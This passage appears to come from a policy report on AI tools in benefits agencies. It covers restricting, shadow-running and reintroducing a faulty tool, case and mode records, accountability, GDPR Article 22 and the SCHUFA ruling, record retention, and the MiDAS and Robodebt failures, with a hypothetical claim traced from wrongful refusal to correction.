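The Dutch ministry requires the probation service to make all the improvements and verify the whole software implementation before OxRec can return. Verification is a good check for swapped formulas, but correct software can still predict badly, so the service also needs evidence that OxRec is accurate on current cases.

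Shadow running supplies that evidence without exposing anyone to the repaired tool. Finlayson and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals introducing a model in a new setting run it silently before clinicians see its output. In the example agency, the repaired tool would process translated claims in the background until it met the stricter standard for lifting a restriction, which is at most 25 errors in 750 audited claims.

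Shadow running can't show how staff will use the recommendations. After months of deciding alone, they may distrust a tool that now works, or be so relieved to have it back that they stop checking it. The agency should return the tool in stages too, starting with a random tenth of translated claims for one-off payments, where a mistake does less harm. It should measure the catch rate again before extending the tool to monthly benefits, and keep enough trained people on translated claims to withdraw the tool again if necessary.

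## Who answers for a decision, and what must the record show?

When an agency restricts a tool and later brings it back in stages, two people with the same kind of claim can be treated differently in the same week because only one of their caseworkers sees a recommendation. If either claimant appeals a year later, the agency has to show which arrangement applied, what the caseworker knew, and who approved the tool's continued use. The decision letter and a signature don't contain this information.

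### Two linked records

The agency needs one record for each case and another for each change of mode. The case record should contain:

- the claim's segment and the number of the mode in force
- the version of the tool, including its prompts and thresholds
- the inputs as the tool received them, including any translation
- the tool's output
- what the reviewer saw, in what order and when
- the decision, who made it, and the reasons, with the document they rest on

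The mode record should contain:

- the evidence that met the trigger, such as an error count and the limit
- the name of the official who changed the mode
- the segments covered and the settings changed
- when the change took effect, and what happened to claims already in the queue
- when and why the mode ended

The mode number lets the agency list every case decided under a given mode, and it lets an appellant's lawyer trace a refusal to the audits of that segment of cases. Dates alone are a poor substitute, because the mode may change between the tool's recommendation on Monday and the caseworker's decision on Wednesday.

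*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar chain called "decision–action lineage", which runs from source data through recommendation, decision and action to the effect, with an entry for each handoff between AI agents. In a benefits agency, a translation supplier might pass a translated document to the tool, which then passes a summary to a caseworker. The record should hold the original, the translation and the summary so that reviewers don't attribute a translator's mistake to the tool.

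The agency should save the tool's output rather than rely on running the tool again, because a language model can produce a different output from the same input and the vendor may have retired the version used. Staff should correct a record by adding an entry, never by overwriting the old one.

The hardest thing to record is what the reviewer saw. If a log shows that a 40-page file was open for 15 seconds, that is good evidence that nobody read it, but 20 minutes is much weaker evidence that someone did, because the reviewer may have been on the phone. A stated reason that cites something missing from the tool's summary is better evidence of a real review. Closer tracking, such as recording keystrokes, would put staff under constant surveillance and still wouldn't show what they were thinking.

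### Responsibility in each mode

The person who decides a case is often not the one who answers for the tool. A caseworker can't change the tool's version or take it off the screen, so a named official has to answer for those choices.

| Mode | Who decides | Who answers for the tool | New evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The tool or a person, depending on its authority | The official who approved its role | Audits, overrides and appeals | If the tool decides alone, nobody may be able to explain a particular case |
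| Recommendation-only mode | A person | The official who kept its advice on screen | Overrides and the reasons for them | A signature doesn't show whether the reviewer examined the file |
| Expanded human review | Unchanged | The official who set the number of checks and the time for each | Corrections by reviewers | Two reviewers may each rely on the other, and the record doesn't show what both missed |
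| Version rollback | Unchanged | The official who chose the earlier version | Results of both versions on the same cases | Refusals based on the withdrawn version stand until someone reopens them |
| Withdrawal | A person | The same official, for past cases | Unaided decisions, plus hidden output if the tool runs in shadow mode | The tool's automatic log stops, and busy staff may write down less |

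The vendor may also be at fault, but the claimant usually has no contract with it. The agency should correct the claimant's case first and argue with the vendor afterwards.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. People tended to blame a human operator who had only limited control over what the system did. Elish compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this comparison, blaming the operator protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of pilots, whom US aviation rules make responsible for the flight even when they had only partial control of the aircraft's systems.

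The same argument applies to casework. In the example agency, each of the 130 wrongful refusals a month on translated claims is recorded under a caseworker's name, even if the screen showed the same faulty translation that misled the tool. Disciplining the caseworkers changes neither the screen nor the workload, so reviewers will miss about as many wrongful refusals the next month. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that a system can shift a person's attention and confidence while that person remains formally responsible, so the reviewer may not notice the influence.

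Claimants need a named person who can explain a refusal and reverse it, because a decision that belongs to nobody is harder to challenge. But people should be held responsible only for what they had the authority, time and information to do. The reviewer can answer for reading the documents on the screen, the manager for how many files the reviewer gets, and the official in charge of the tool's operating mode for leaving the tool in place after a bad audit.

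When responsibility is divided, each person can blame another. The agency can limit this risk by naming one person for each duty in the mode record, and by correcting a wrong refusal without waiting to establish who was at fault.

Tests with inserted errors help show whether a reviewer is doing poorly or the task is too hard for most reviewers. If reviewers overall catch only half of the inserted errors, someone who misses one has done an average job. If they catch 95 percent overall and one reviewer catches only half, that reviewer needs help or different work.

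The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, similarly tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to log each override with the reasons, in *Human review*, part of its audit material. In 2019 it had already said that reviewers must be confident they won't suffer for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

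### When a score is already a decision

European law also addresses the claim that a tool merely advises. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

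SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). It went through three conditions:

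1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of automated profiling.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

The judges concluded that calculating the score was itself an automated decision because the bank "draws strongly" on it. They also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't have the information.

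The ruling depends heavily on the third point. As a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The court gave no percentage above which a user counts as drawing strongly on a score.

A fixed percentage would be a poor test anyway, for the same reasons that the override rate is a poor measure of errors. In the constructed example, staff accept 84 percent of the recommended denials on translated claims and 95 percent on standard claims, yet they catch half of the tool's errors in each segment. An agency needs to measure the catch rate to show that its staff really decide.

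The argument about a gap in protection is weaker when a benefits agency runs its own tool, because the agency can explain both the score and the refusal, whereas SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies. But the main reasoning doesn't depend on who owns the tool, so an EU agency shouldn't assume that switching to recommendation-only mode takes it outside Article 22. It would be safer to ensure that a law authorises the automated step and provides the safeguards.

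The largest recent penalty under Article 22 concerned a company that, in the regulator's view, had no human in the process. The Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority, CNIL. Uber called the fine disproportionate, said its policies include human reviews, and announced an appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). The case can't settle how good a review has to be. But the regulator treated even temporary deactivations as significant decisions, which should concern agencies that automatically suspend payments during a fraud check.

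### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK has loosened its version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have generally been allowed to make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, sets out what human involvement requires. For every decision, a person should assess it before it takes effect, look at the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system's limits. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. The organisation should record how the person took part. The guidance isn't final, and in November 2026 ICO's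 *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The ICO has also studied employers' use of recruitment software. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager picked the candidates. *Meaningful human involvement*, published by the ICO, describes a manager who studies the candidates marked green, looks at some marked amber, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. One recruitment round can therefore contain both human and solely automated decisions, and the candidates who lose out are the ones who got no real review.

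A benefits agency that checks only recommended denials has the opposite pattern, which is much better for claimants. But if nobody looks at the recommended grants, the draft guidance would class them as automated decisions. The agency could still make them with the safeguards, though it would need to meet stricter conditions for decisions based on health data, including those on most disability claims.

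ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) describes safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM) that let people get information about a decision, give their views, ask for a human review and contest the outcome. The organisation normally has one month to act on a request. The ICO recommends keeping an audit trail of the key decision points and says that frequent reversals may point to a problem with the system. An agency could make frequent reversals a trigger for restricting the tool, but a low number of reversals, like a low number of appeals, is weak evidence that the tool works well.

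### How long the records last

The AI Act's logging duties will apply to these tools from December 2027. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act lists specific fields to log, including who verified each result, but it has no such list for benefit tools. An agency's log could therefore comply with the Act without showing what the caseworker looked at.

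Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is far too short for benefit claims, because errors can last for years. The Dutch probation service, for example, used wrong formulas for about seven years before it corrected them. Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the tool's role in many high-risk decisions, which an agency would struggle to provide after deleting the log. It would be sensible to keep the case record for as long as anyone can appeal the decision or the agency can reopen it.

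In the United States, federal agencies may destroy official records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on 21 August 2026, explains that whether AI material counts as a record depends on how the agency uses it. Output that an agency saves in its own system and uses for official business is likely to be a record. Results that nobody acts on and logs that an AI platform merely keeps are probably not records.

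Under this test, a recommendation that a caseworker relied on should count as an agency record. Output from shadow running might not count at first, but it would once the agency used it to decide whether to bring the tool back. Logs stored only on a vendor's computers may never become agency records, so an agency that wants them has to copy them into its own system.

The National Archives allows agencies to destroy "intermediary" records, which are used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. This leaves a loophole. An agency could argue that a recommendation is only a step towards the decision letter and delete it on the day the letter goes out.

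The guidance also gives agencies good grounds for keeping the tool's recommendations. Agencies' policies must protect the legal rights of the people affected and make proper scrutiny possible. In one example, an agency keeps the prompts its staff used for a document search in the case file, in case it later has to explain the search in court. An agency that owes people an appeal can make the same argument for keeping recommendations, and its records policy should require this before anyone deletes them. The agency needs to address the software version separately, because unmodified commercial software isn't a federal record.

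Public registers of algorithms describe a tool in general, so they don't show someone with a refusal letter what happened in their case. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with eight people, among them city staff and ombudsmen, to study a Dutch city's register entry for software that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The study was small, but the group identified dangers that nobody could have seen from the register alone, including wrongful refusals that people had no way to contest.

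### Michigan and Robodebt

Two older systems show what happens when an agency finds a fault late. Neither used modern AI, but both produced accusations against large numbers of people.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a fraud-detection system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared what people had reported with their employers' records. In some cases it spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, so weeks without work seemed to have income. It sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and failure to reply could lead to a finding of fraud. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, and the state took money from wages and tax refunds.

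The state later reviewed the findings made up to August 2015. It found that 85 percent of the 40,195 findings the software made alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had some part, for a total of about 44,000 wrong findings. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference doesn't measure how much staff helped. But a record showing only that a human was involved would have been weak evidence that a finding was correct, since nearly half of those findings were wrong.

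Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed victims to seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

Australia made a similar mistake with its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The government took a person's annual income from tax records and averaged it over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing while on benefits for the other half, the average was A$1,000 a fortnight. They therefore seemed to have hidden A$1,000 of income each time they claimed. The government then asked people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years before.

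In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, set aside several debts on appeal because averaging couldn't prove them. The government didn't challenge those rulings but kept raising debts against other people in the same way. When an agency loses an appeal about a method it uses in thousands of cases, that loss should count as a trigger, just as a single grave error can.

The government conceded in a court case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million, and a class-action settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million. The judge who approved the settlement put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In September 2025, after a royal commission exposed how officials ignored warnings, the government agreed to pay another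 A$475 million.

Refunds can't undo everything that followed from losing the money. Ji argues for "counterfactual reparation", which means acknowledging and repairing the alternatives that a failed AI-mediated decision closed off. Someone who lost a home after a wrongful refusal needs more than the missed payments. An agency can't always repair such losses, but it can at least ask people what they lost because of the refusal.

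### Finding everyone affected

The search has to go back to the day the fault began, which is usually well before the audit that revealed it. Suppose the translation supplier's new layout arrived on 4 March and caused all of the tool's wrongful refusals of translated claims until the agency restricted the tool on 6 May. The case records would then contain about 1,400 refusals, roughly 270 of them wrong.

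If the agency waited for appeals, it would find few of the 270 wrongful refusals. At the 5 percent rate assumed for people with translated documents, about 13 people would appeal and win. Deciding all 1,400 claims again would take about 2,100 hours, or nearly eight hours for each wrongful refusal found. That is a lot of staff time, but the agency made the mistake, and the other 257 people have no reason to know about it.

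The agency can run the repaired tool on the closed claims and start with those the tool would now grant. It shouldn't use the tool to rule anyone out, since the repair may have missed something. A different caseworker should decide each claim from the original documents without seeing the first decision. If the agency is collecting money on the basis of a suspect decision, it should stop without waiting for the new decision.

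Good records also reduce the number of claims the agency has to reopen. If they include the inputs, it can pick out the claims with the new layout, rather than reopening everything from those two months because only the date was recorded. Without a record of what staff concluded before they saw the tool's output, the agency may never learn how much the output affected their decisions, as happened with the Dutch probation tool.

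### One claim from refusal to correction

A hypothetical claim shows how the two records work together. A woman with three children applies for a monthly benefit. Her income is $2,100 a month, above the $1,500 limit for one person but below the $2,900 limit for a household of four. The supplier's new layout puts the children on the second page of the translated family certificate.

| Date | Entry | Record |
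|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Claim arrives. The tool reads only the first page, records a household of one and recommends denial | Case |
| 24 March | Reviewer sees the recommendation at 10:02, then the first page of the translation, and refuses the claim at 10:13 because of income. Normal mode | Case |
| 6 May | Audit finds 36 wrongly recommended denials in 250 translated claims for monthly benefits. The red zone begins at 23 | Mode |
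| 6 May | Named official hides recommended denials in that segment and orders fresh translations | Mode |
| 11 May | Staff trace the fault to the layout change of 4 March | Mode |
| 20 May | A second caseworker reads the original certificate and grants the claim from 20 March | Case |
| 21 September | Official ends the restriction after 16 errors in 750 audited claims | Mode |

The woman didn't appeal, but the agency found her because her case record held the translation in the new layout. The same supplier translated documents for monthly benefits and one-off payments, so the list included claims for both, although the audit that met the trigger covered only monthly benefits. It also included people whose claims the agency had granted, because misreading a household as too small could have made their payments too low.

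On 6 May, reviewers had seen a recommended denial for 90 claims but had not yet decided them. The official gave those claims to other caseworkers, who decided them without the recommendation, and noted this in the mode record.

The case record also shows whether the first reviewer was at fault. The review screen had loaded only the first page of the certificate, so the reviewer couldn't have seen the children listed on the second. The official in charge of the tool has to answer for that screen. If the log had shown that the second page was available and the reviewer never opened it, the agency would then have checked how many files that reviewer had to finish that day.

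The woman receives $760 for the two months she missed, at $380 a month. She learns from the letter that software misread her certificate and that a person has now decided the claim from the original. The letter also includes instructions for reporting any other losses the refusal caused. The restriction lasts four more months, until the repaired tool meets the stricter standard for lifting it. With the 4 percent limit for monthly benefits, that standard allows at most 19 errors in 750 claims. The tool then returns in stages, under a new mode number.
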